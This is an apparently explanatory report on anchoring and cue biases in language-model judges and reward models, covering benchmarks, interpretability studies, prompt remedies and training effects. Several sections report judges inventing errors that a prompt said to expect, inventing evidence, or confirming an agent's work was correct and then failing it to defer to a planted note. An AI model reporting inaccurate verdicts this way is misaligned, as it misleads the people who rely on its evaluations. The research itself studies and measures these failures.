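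The table compares this with training on ordinary pairs. The bias column gives the percentage of correct verdicts that a cue overturned, and the other columns give accuracy on general benchmarks.

| Judge | Training data | Bias | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, writes text | ordinary | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, writes text | with cues | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
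| Qwen2.5 7B, reward model | ordinary | 33.3 | 89.9 | 60.9 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward model | with cues | 12.2 | 90.6 | 58.3 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | ordinary | 31.2 | 89.4 | 60.6 | 72.1 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | with cues | 9.3 | 89.9 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 70.1 |

Bias fell by about half for the text-writing judge and by more for the reward models. Scores dropped mainly on JudgeBench, where all three models lost 2.6 to 4.0 points. The reward models improved slightly elsewhere, although they were also trained with a different loss, which may account for some of the change.

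The text-writing judge had its lowest bias when trained on one pair with a cue for every four ordinary pairs. With equal numbers of each, its bias was higher, at 11.9%, and its RewardBench accuracy fell to 75.2%.

These results show signs of overcorrection. The Llama reward model trained on cues was right 77.2% of the time before the researchers added cues to the test pairs and 83.7% of the time afterwards. A judge that ignored cues should do about equally well on both versions. Filtering may have made the altered pairs somewhat easier, but a reward model trained on ordinary pairs fell from 79.8% to 60.0% on the same test. More likely, the model trained on cues treats a cue as evidence against an answer, because the stylistic cues appeared only in worse answers during both training and testing.

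In the training data, GPT-4o also added gender and race cues to worse answers. This is a particular concern because it could teach a reward model to mark down anyone who mentions their gender or race. The published results after training average over all the biases, so they don't show whether this happened.

### Cost and access

Prompts and detectors work on closed models, and their cost grows with the number of labels. Soumik estimates that the combined strategy costs about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, so labeling 200,000 pairs would cost about $200 or $3,000. Adding the bias detector would cost about $480 more and take 1.5 seconds per pair.

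Training requires access to the judge's weights and costs more up front. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning a reasoning judge took two or three passes through the data, each about 10 hours on 8 Nvidia A100 processors. Reinforcement learning took another 20 to 40 hours on 32 of them. The total was roughly 800 to 1,500 processor-hours, not counting any labelling. A conventional reward model has no judging instructions to rewrite, so the only real options are to train it or correct its scores.

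A trained open judge stays the same until its developers change it, but some of the names Soumik used for closed models can later point to newer versions. A prompt that helped in the spring of 2025 therefore needs testing again on whatever model the name now points to.

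## Anchoring when models estimate numbers, from 2025

A number earlier in the prompt, called an anchor, can also sway a model. Before testing this on judges, researchers measured it by asking models for quantities with a known value, such as the weight of a pelican. The anchor and the answer are then on the same scale, so the anchor's effect is easy to calculate.

### The anchoring index

The usual measure comes from psychology. One group sees a low anchor, another sees a high one, and the anchoring index is

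(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index was (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36. Later experiments with people usually gave 0.4 to 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025).

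*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024), an early study of anchoring in models, gave GPT models misleading hints in the form of facts or expert opinions. Stronger models still followed the hints, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hint solved the problem.

Huang and colleagues then built a larger test called SynAnchors. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and people filtered them and looked up the true values. In 60 higher-or-lower questions, the model first says whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, is higher or lower than an anchor such as 2,500, then gives its own estimate. The other 40 are stray-number questions, which open with an irrelevant statement such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." The researchers asked each higher-or-lower question 100 times with each anchor, and each stray-number question 100 times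 with the stray number and 100 times without it.

A higher-or-lower question counts as anchored if the two sets of answers differ significantly and the index is above 0.4. A stray-number question counts if the answers differ significantly and the average change is above 20%. The table shows six of the 11 models.

| Model | Anchoring index | Higher-or-lower questions anchored (%) | Stray-number questions anchored (%) |
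|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.463 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.475 | 48.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.321 | 33.3 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7 | 15.0 |

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. The 1974 result, at 0.36, would not count as anchoring. The 20% rule is easy to meet by chance. A model that answers 8 or 12 at random, whatever the slot machine shows, has an average change of 21%, so only the significance test excludes such noise. Both measures leave out the direction of the change, so neither rule requires the answers to move towards the anchor.

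Many other choices can affect the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combines nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gives 2,430 versions of nominally the same experiment. Researchers who each run only a few of these versions could reach different conclusions.

### Attempts to weaken the pull

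Huang and colleagues tried several remedies for anchoring on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Asking the models to think carefully slightly increased the share of anchored questions in both. Giving them background knowledge raised Llama's share from 34.7% to 50.5% and left Qwen's at 40.0%. Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations lowered the share by 1.4 points for Llama and 3.0 points for Qwen.

In the most successful remedy, the model first set out its own standard for the answer, then used it to answer. On higher-or-lower questions, the anchored share fell from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. On stray-number questions, it rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. Part of that rise may not be anchoring, since extra reasoning could make answers vary more and the measure counts any change as anchoring.

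Huang and colleagues call reasoning the most promising direction because of this remedy and the reasoning models' low scores. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, they simulated price negotiations and told the seller to use an anchor.

But reasoning models may do better for another reason, such as knowing more of the answers. A more direct test is to vary how much the same model reasons. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) did this and found that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring. Telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five test questions, but by an average of only 0.015 on the study's scale, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Five questions are too few for a firm conclusion.

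### Confidence and accuracy

Changes in a model's probabilities can reveal anchoring that does not show in its final answer. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured such changes in six open models and found mostly positive anchoring effects that varied widely in size.

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, asked which models and questions are most vulnerable. They took 50 factual questions from a collection of human anchoring experiments and put a slot-machine sentence before each one. For the age at which Gandhi died, the low anchor was 64 and the high anchor 79. They then calculated the probability that a model gave to each of nine possible answers, with and without the anchor. The measure of susceptibility is the total variation distance,

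½ Σ |P(answer without anchor) − P(answer with anchor)|,

summed over the nine answers. A distance of 0.10 means that the anchor moved a tenth of the probability from some answers to others.

They tested versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured certainty as the highest probability the model gave any answer without an anchor, and accuracy as how close its average estimate was to the truth. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty lowered the distance by about 0.04. Once certainty was in the regression, accuracy had no detectable effect, so the anchor shifted confidently wrong estimates about as much as confidently right ones. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test to 99 questions.

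Some of this resistance follows from how log-odds convert to probabilities. If an anchor adds 0.5 to the log-odds of one of two possible answers, that answer's probability rises from 50% to 62%, but only from 5% to 8%. The confident model's probabilities therefore move about a quarter as far. Low certainty is a useful warning that an anchor may shift a model's answer, but the smaller shift in confident models doesn't show that they process the anchor differently.

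Post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, changed how strongly certainty predicted resistance. When Owusu and Feldman pooled results across models, certainty barely predicted resistance in base models, which have had no post-training, but predicted it much more strongly in models tuned to follow instructions and in models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Within each base model, certainty did predict resistance, although only weakly for Qwen. The two base models seem to express certainty on different scales, which hides the relation when their results are pooled.

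High anchors had more effect than low ones. In the base models, at least 92% of the shifts were towards the anchor, whether high or low. In the instruction-tuned models, this fell to 78–86% for high anchors and 50–64% for low ones, so some of the distance measured after a low anchor reflects general instability rather than anchoring. The regression also doesn't adjust for how far each anchor is from the truth. In the Gandhi example, one anchor was 14 years off his actual age at death, 78, and the other was one year off.

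### Early or late in the network

Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B to find the layers where an anchor takes effect. They ran the model normally, ran it again with a corrupted input, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the original answer. The states at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and generally no more than the states at the words naming the subject of the question. They concluded that anchoring is shallow and that other information in the prompt could dilute it.

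This conclusion rests on ten questions in one model. The states at an anchor's position also stop affecting the answer once later positions contain its information, so the anchor could still influence the answer in later layers through those positions.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, followed the connections between components instead. They turned 100 questions into multiple-choice problems with nine options and compared each anchored prompt with a copy in which a string of X's replaced the number. Their measure was

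m = score of the correct option − score of the option equal to the anchor,

using the model's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. On average, anchors lowered m in all four models they tested, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They ranked the connections by their estimated contribution to this drop. To check the ranking, they ran the model with the top connections set to their values from the prompt without a number and everything else set to its values from the anchored prompt. If a small set of connections restores most of the original m, the anchor influences m mostly through those connections.

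In Llama, the important connections were concentrated in the earlier layers, which partly agrees with Huang and colleagues, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later layers. A correction that acts only on early layers might therefore miss much of the anchoring in Qwen.

Low and high anchors acted through much the same pathways. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and a set found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Instruction tuning made more difference. In the Qwen base model, the top 5% of connections for low anchors restored 92% of the change in m, but the set found in the instruction-tuned version restored only 29%. One correction, which Owusu and colleagues did not try to build, might therefore handle both kinds of anchor, but developers would need to retest it after further training.

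Their measure is also incomplete. In the instruction-tuned Llama, high anchors lowered m considerably but hardly moved the average estimate, and the two changes were only weakly correlated (0.18). The pathways explain the competition between two options better than they explain the model's overall estimate.

### When following the number makes sense

An anchoring index above zero doesn't by itself show a bias. If a reliable source gives a number, a model that is unsure should move towards it. Suppose the model's own estimate has a typical error of s₀ and the source's number has an independent typical error of s₁. The most accurate way to combine them is to move from the model's estimate towards the source's number by the fraction

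w = s₀² / (s₀² + s₁²).

If a high and a low number come from equally reliable sources, this ideal reasoner's anchoring index equals w. When the model and the source have equal errors, the index is 0.5, in the middle of the human range. A model whose error is three times the source's should have an index of 0.9, and one whose error is a third of the source's should have 0.1. If the number is random, the index should be 0, however unsure the model is.

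The source of the number matters as much as the size of the shift. In the slot-machine tests, the number is clearly irrelevant. The higher-or-lower questions in SynAnchors give no source for the anchor, and someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may well have chosen a plausible figure. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) excluded 19 of the 60 questions because they have no factual answer, including questions about personal preferences and bargaining. In a negotiation, the other side's figure can be evidence about what they will accept.

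The stray-number questions are therefore better evidence of bias. The larger models did much better on them, with 5% to 20% of questions anchored for the last four models in the table. A statement about a slot machine gives the model enough information to ignore the number, even if some pull is arguably a reasonable habit because numbers in a prompt are usually relevant.

The same ambiguity affects *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. The median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model essentially repeated the anchor, even when the prompt named the effect being tested. People typically fall in between, relying partly on an anchor when they have partial knowledge. A model has little besides the anchor to go on when the quantity is invented, so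 whether repeating the number is a mistake depends on where it supposedly came from.

AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues presented in 2026, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. Jhang draws the same distinction with identical numbers, attributing them to an unrelated random-number generator in one version of the prompt and to a "reliable reference source" in the other. The anchors are the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5. The index uses logarithms, so that an estimate 50% too high counts as much as one too low by the same factor:

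[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

Suppose the true value is 300, so the anchors are 200 and 450. If the model answers 290 and 310 when the numbers are random, the index is 0.08. If it answers 220 and 420 when they come from the reliable source, the index is 0.80. The difference, 0.72, measures how much the source changes the anchors' effect. A small difference isn't necessarily a fault, because both "reliable" numbers are wrong and a model that can answer correctly shouldn't be influenced by them.

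Jhang tested the design on 50 questions in the autumn of 2026. The average index for random numbers was low for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b. It was about 0.95 for the small model Qwen3 8B, run without reasoning, so that model's estimates moved almost as far as the random numbers did. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

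These figures are only suggestive. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, but none of the planned tests confirmed an anchoring effect. The tests for Claude and gpt-oss-120b found no significant effect of random numbers, which doesn't prove there is none. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered too many questions correctly in a trial run, so Jhang dropped their anchoring tests. The Qwen result is large, but it was purely descriptive from the start. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the strongest current models shift their estimates toward random numbers, and little information about questions they can't already answer.

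### Limited computation

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys argued in 2018 that human anchoring reflects a rational use of limited cognitive resources. On their account, people adjust too little because each step away from the anchor takes time, and they stop when further accuracy is no longer worth the time. Their estimates are biased as a result, but even following a random number might be reasonable if ignoring it takes effort.

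Owusu and Feldman suggest that anchoring in models may reflect a similar trade-off between uncertainty and computation. Their experiment is hard to explain this way, because they scored fixed answers without letting the model reason first. The model did the same amount of computation per token whether it was certain or not, so it couldn't stop adjusting early. If models adjusted step by step, longer reasoning should also move their estimates further from the anchor, but *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found no such improvement.

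## Anchoring when models judge answers, 2026

An answer has no true score, so researchers measure anchoring by varying what a judge sees before it scores the same answer. Anchoring can occur in several ways during labelling. A system that revises answers may keep the previous score in the prompt. A judge may write several scores in one reply, or score several answers from one prompt. Human annotators may see a model's suggested label before they choose their own.

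### Several scores in one reply

A language model writes one token at a time, so it reads each score it has written before writing the next. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one reply. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores.

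The large gap doesn't prove that the first score caused the second. A judge that forms one overall impression of a summary would give it similar scores on every criterion even in separate calls. Psychologists call this a halo effect. A second test is more informative because it changed only the order of the criteria. The rank correlation between GPT-3.5's coherence scores and the experts' scores fell slightly, from 0.400 when coherence came first to 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came last. Stureborg and colleagues advise asking for one criterion per reply.

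People show halo effects too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares model judges with two human raters on each of two sets of student essays. It measures halo as the correlation that remains between a rater's scores on different traits after a statistical model accounts for other influences. On one set, the correlation was 0.19 for the median judge and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On the other, it was 0.37 for the median judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the people. No judge exceeded the more halo-prone person on either set.

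Some developers now follow the advice to separate criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion per call for its main results. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), an evaluation tool, adopted the same rule after finding that judges did substantially worse when one prompt covered several criteria. But separate calls cost more because each one repeats the whole conversation. For that reason, *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, has the judge answer every yes-or-no question about an answer in a single call.

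### Several answers in one prompt

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four answers to each of 63,967 instructions. They put all four answers in one prompt so that GPT-4 would apply the same standard to each. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each score.

The same arrangement could also shift each answer's score towards the previous one. Suppose GPT-4 would give three answers 5, 3.0 and 3.3 if it saw each alone, but moves each score 30% of the way towards the score it just gave. The second answer then gets 3.6 and the third gets 3.39, so the second beats the third despite being worse. If the order is random, such reversals mostly add noise, but they would add a consistent bias if one model's answers usually followed strong ones.

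This is an inference, since Cui and colleagues did not test for anchoring. Their closest comparison gives no sign that it did much harm. They also had GPT-4 give each answer an overall score in a separate call. A reward model trained on these scores and other data matched human preferences on 69.9% of pairs across four test sets, compared with 71.0% when the averaged scores from the shared prompts were used instead. However, the shared prompts also had GPT-4 score four aspects of quality separately, which may have improved the scores enough to hide any harm from anchoring.

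### Suggested labels and human annotators

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers marked themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, in quotes from community conversations. Five people read each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Without help, majorities chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. When the workers could see GPT-4's picks, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were displayed.

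The suggestions changed what the data seemed to show. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 of the 200 quotes to 19. GPT-4 also looked more accurate, because its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match with the human labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the labelers had seen its suggestions. The crowdworkers were no faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident.

Following the suggestions may sometimes have been reasonable, because the task was subjective, people working alone agreed only moderately, and a suggestion can point out a theme that a reader has missed. Including deliberately wrong suggestions would have separated that benefit from anchoring. Schroeder and colleagues studied themes rather than preferences, so any effect on preference labels is an inference. If annotators follow a judge's suggested choice in the same way, their labels can't serve as an independent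 check on that judge.

### An earlier score kept in the prompt

The most direct test of anchoring in judges comes from Kapetanovic and colleagues. They wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 produced one competent but unexceptional answer to each, and these 20 texts stayed the same throughout. Eight judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

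- In the baseline, the prompt contained the task, the answer and the scoring rubric.
- In the revision condition, a note added that the answer was a revision.
- In the anchored condition, the note also gave an attempt number and a "prior score".

The researchers drew the prior score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text, but they presented it as genuine in the prompt. The score was always below the pass mark, as it would be in a system that sends only failed answers back for revision.

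Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Of the 192,000 attempted calls, 185,271 gave a usable score. Repeated calls on the same text provide little evidence of how a judge would treat other texts, so the intervals in the table reflect variation between the 20 texts. The changes compare the anchored condition with the baseline.

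| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
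| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though two of them changed very little. Claude's scores fell the most in points, but the wide interval shows that the drop varied greatly from text to text. Relative to the usual spread of each judge's scores, Llama 3.2 3B changed the most, by 0.71 standard deviations compared with Claude's 0.44. The small rises in pass rate for two Llama models could be due to chance.

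The effect was weakest for code review, at −0.05 on average, and between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other kinds of task. Temperature made little difference. The researchers also checked whether scores fell only because they started near the top of the scale. Where the baseline average was between 3 and 4.5, the earlier score still lowered the average by 0.23 points.

Twenty texts are a small sample, and the judges are models from 2024 and 2025. The results show that an earlier score can strongly affect the scores some judges give, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of the effect for newer judges or other kinds of text.

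### The score's presence and its size

In classic anchoring, a lower anchor gives a lower estimate. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether this holds for model judges by examining the probabilities behind GPT-4.1's scores for one creative-writing text on which the effect was strong. They used earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The average score was 5.00 in the baseline, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score.

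Without the metadata, GPT-4.1 gave a 93% probability to a score beginning with 5 and 7% to one beginning with 4. With the metadata, almost all of the probability moved to 4, and the result was practically the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The researchers call this a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of the metadata matters more than the size of the score. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weak version of it, and two larger Llama models showed no clear shift.

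These probabilities cover only the first digit. An average of 4.36 means GPT-4.1 usually wrote decimals after the 4, and those decimals could still have depended on the earlier score.

If the size of the earlier score really doesn't matter, the judge's behaviour is harder to defend as a sensible use of evidence, since a genuine 1.0 is much stronger evidence of a poor text than a genuine 3.9. "Anchoring" may also be the wrong word. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, and usually well below what the text would otherwise have received, so a judge that marks down any text that scored badly before would produce the same results as one that moves towards the earlier score.

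*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that negative cues consistently lowered scores across seven judges, while most positive cues did little, which fits this explanation. Testing high earlier scores on mediocre texts would help show whether the explanation is right. A prompt of the same form with an irrelevant number would also help, because the anchored condition added an attempt number as well as a score.

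### A warning and step-by-step analysis

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1 with a single summary. In one prompt, they asked the judge to analyze each criterion before giving a score. In the other, they warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. The last column shows how much the judge's score changed for each extra point in the earlier score.

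| Prompt | No earlier score | Earlier score shown | Change | Effect of one extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Neither remedy reduced the drop, and step-by-step analysis increased it by about half. With the plain prompt, the size of the earlier score clearly affected GPT-4.1's score, unlike in the creative-writing test. The four earlier scores averaged 2.48, 1.77 points below the judge's own 4.25. GPT-4.1 moved 0.43 points towards them, about a quarter of the way, and each extra point in the earlier score raised its score by about a quarter of a point. An ordinary pull towards the earlier score would produce this result, so the threshold-like pattern isn't a general rule even for this judge.

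With the warning, the judge's scores no longer rose with the anchor, but the judge still marked the summary down by nearly half a point. A developer who checked only whether higher anchors gave higher scores would conclude that the warning had worked.

### Wrong labels on real messages

The same researchers then tested verdicts that could be checked against human labels. They used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. A small Llama model had sorted each message into one of three classes, getting 219 right and 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 judged the messages again, with and without an earlier label in the prompt. This label was always wrong. It was Llama's own label for the messages Llama had got wrong, and a randomly chosen wrong label for the rest. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4.1 classified correctly.

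| Prompt | Llama wrong, no label shown | Llama wrong, wrong label shown | Llama right, no label shown | Llama right, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.6 | 11.3 | 76.3 | 68.5 |
| Step by step | 36.9 | 22.5 | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| Warning | 29.7 | 22.5 | 74.4 | 74.4 |

With the plain prompt, the wrong label almost halved the share of errors that GPT-4.1 corrected. The revision note alone left that share unchanged at 23.0%. On the messages that Llama had got right, GPT-4.1 was correct 167 times without a label, and the wrong label changed 17 of those verdicts (10.2%) to match it.

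The warning helped more here than with scores. Accuracy did not change on average for messages Llama got right (95% interval from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6), but the label still reduced corrections by about 7 points for messages it got wrong. Step-by-step analysis helped GPT-4.1 correct more errors but lowered its accuracy on the other messages, even with no label in the prompt.

The test measures the harm from following labels, but not how much following correct ones would have helped. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 messages (48.8%) and Llama was right on 49.7%, so about half of Llama's labels would have been correct in real use. A judge that is no more accurate than an earlier source has some reason to use that source's labels. Still, the experiment shows that a second opinion loses much of its value as a check when the judge can see the first.

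Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving the earlier score or label out of the prompt wherever the workflow allows, because this avoids anchoring entirely. They don't recommend either prompt remedy for general use, because the results differed between the two tests.

### A stated number of errors

A prompt can also anchor a judge by stating how many errors to expect. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages, each with three to seven language errors. One version of the prompt overstated the number of errors by two, and another understated it by two.

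When the number of errors stated in the prompt changed, two GPT and two Claude models changed the number they reported by 3.3 to 3.7, or 82% to 94% of the difference between the stated numbers. Two Gemini models changed theirs by only about 0.2, but they reported too few errors whatever the prompt stated, so this isn't clear evidence that they resist anchoring. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt stated six, it reported the same error and five unfounded ones, including four that referred to spaces that weren't in the passage.

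Stating the true number of errors made the models appear to improve at proofreading much more than they did. In a follow-up with 83 passages, a score based only on the count rose by 0.22 on average, while a score based on the actual corrections rose by 0.04.

The prompt said that the text had "exactly" that many errors and told the model to find them, so a model that complied was arguably following instructions. Yang acknowledges that the design can't separate this from anchoring. Either way, if someone used the reports to grade answers, an answer could lose marks for errors that the prompt had led the judge to invent.

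### Judges that can check for themselves

A judge that can examine the evidence should rely less on an earlier verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that assess AI agents' work on tasks such as fixing software or moving a database. The judges could read the full record of the agent's actions, run code and inspect the resulting files.

Each judge assessed each piece of work three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judges then repeated this with a note in the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, the judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts after seeing the note. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, but deferred to the expert and failed the agent anyway.

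The wording of the note strongly affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model the researchers studied most closely. Notes stating that there was an error changed its judgments far more than notes asking it to check for one. Confident wording and a more credible source also increased the effect. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. On four of the five datasets, notes more easily led judges to fail good work than to pass bad work.

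A panel of three models classified what had gone wrong by comparing the judge's reasoning with and without the note. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early. Opus was on the panel and had the tie-breaking vote, so the exact shares warrant some caution.

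The Claude judges were also more likely to change a correct verdict when they had investigated for longer. The extra investigation may not have caused the change, since difficult cases may take longer and leave more room for doubt. Still, the result suggests that telling these judges to investigate for longer won't solve the problem.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. The table also shows how often the note led the judge to correct a wrong verdict.

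| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Cite evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check of every failing verdict | 16% | 29% |

Suppose the judge is right about 80 of 100 pieces of work, and a note contradicts every verdict. Without a remedy, it loses about 14 correct verdicts and gains 6, a net loss of about 8. The warning reduces the net loss to about 2, with 4 correct verdicts lost and about 2 gained. The balance would differ if the notes were usually right, as a real expert's might be. Only about a third of the helpful corrections came from better investigation by the judge. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other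 cues.

### Anchors used on purpose

Some developers give a judge a scored example to steady its use of the scale, but the example can also bias its scores, as the earlier experiments would suggest. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) noticed that adding one example of a 4-point answer to a financial assistant's judge shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

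They then had five judges score answers from 1 to 5, showing them a reference answer to the same question and its score. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give similar scores to the answers they judged. A reference with a score of 5 changed 35% to 49% of all scores, but it improved the scoring, giving the highest or nearly the highest agreement with human scores without pulling most answers up to 5.

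Li and colleagues changed the reference answer's text and score together, so their results don't show which one influenced the judges. A reference with full marks shows the judge what a good answer contains, so its benefit may have little to do with the number. A reference with a score of 2 likewise gives the judge a poor answer along with a low number.

An example from a different question can't give away the answer, and it seems to help much less. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on RewardBench 2, where the judge must give the best of four answers the highest score. With one call per answer, GPT-5.4 was right 71.7% of the time. Adding a good example and its score raised this to 72.4%, and adding a bad one raised it to 73.8%. The margin of error on the 71.7% figure is about 2 points.

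Averaging eight scores per answer raised accuracy to 81.5%, and adding the bad example raised it only to 81.7%. The example therefore seems to do little beyond reducing random variation. Averaging does that better, but at about five times the original cost. Lail and Markham work for Composo AI, which sells evaluation tools, but this result doesn't favour a complicated product.

In benchmarks, "anchor" also means a fixed model whose answers are compared with those of every other model, such as GPT-4 Turbo in AlpacaEval. The choice of anchor can distort a ranking even if the judge has no anchoring bias. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the anchor on a benchmark of 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with one based on every pair of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation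 was 0.957 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, from the middle of the ranking, but 0.818 for o3, the strongest model, and 0.827 for Llama 4 Maverick, a weak one.

On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so the verdicts on those prompts don't show which of the other models is better. Detecting a 55% to 45% advantage between two models takes 617 prompts on which their results differ. With o3 as the comparison, getting that many takes about 1,372 prompts in total, far more than the benchmark has. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend using a model of middling ability as the comparison.

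Their results concern rankings, but the same problem would arise in training data if a developer compared every new answer with one excellent answer. Almost every label would favour the excellent answer, so the labels would provide little information about which new answers were better.

### From an anchored score to a trained model

None of the studies cited here has traced an anchor's effect from the label through a reward model to a trained policy, so any effect on the reward model or policy has to be inferred from how labels are used in training.

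Anchoring does the most harm to preference comparisons when the anchor regularly falls on one kind of answer. An anchor that shifts both answers in a pair equally doesn't affect their comparison, and one that falls on either answer at random mostly adds noise. But if a system scores first drafts without metadata and shows the judge the earlier, failing score when it scores revised answers, a judge like GPT-4.1 would mark the revisions down by about 0.4 points on average. First drafts would then win too many close pairs, and the reward model would score them too high relative to revisions.

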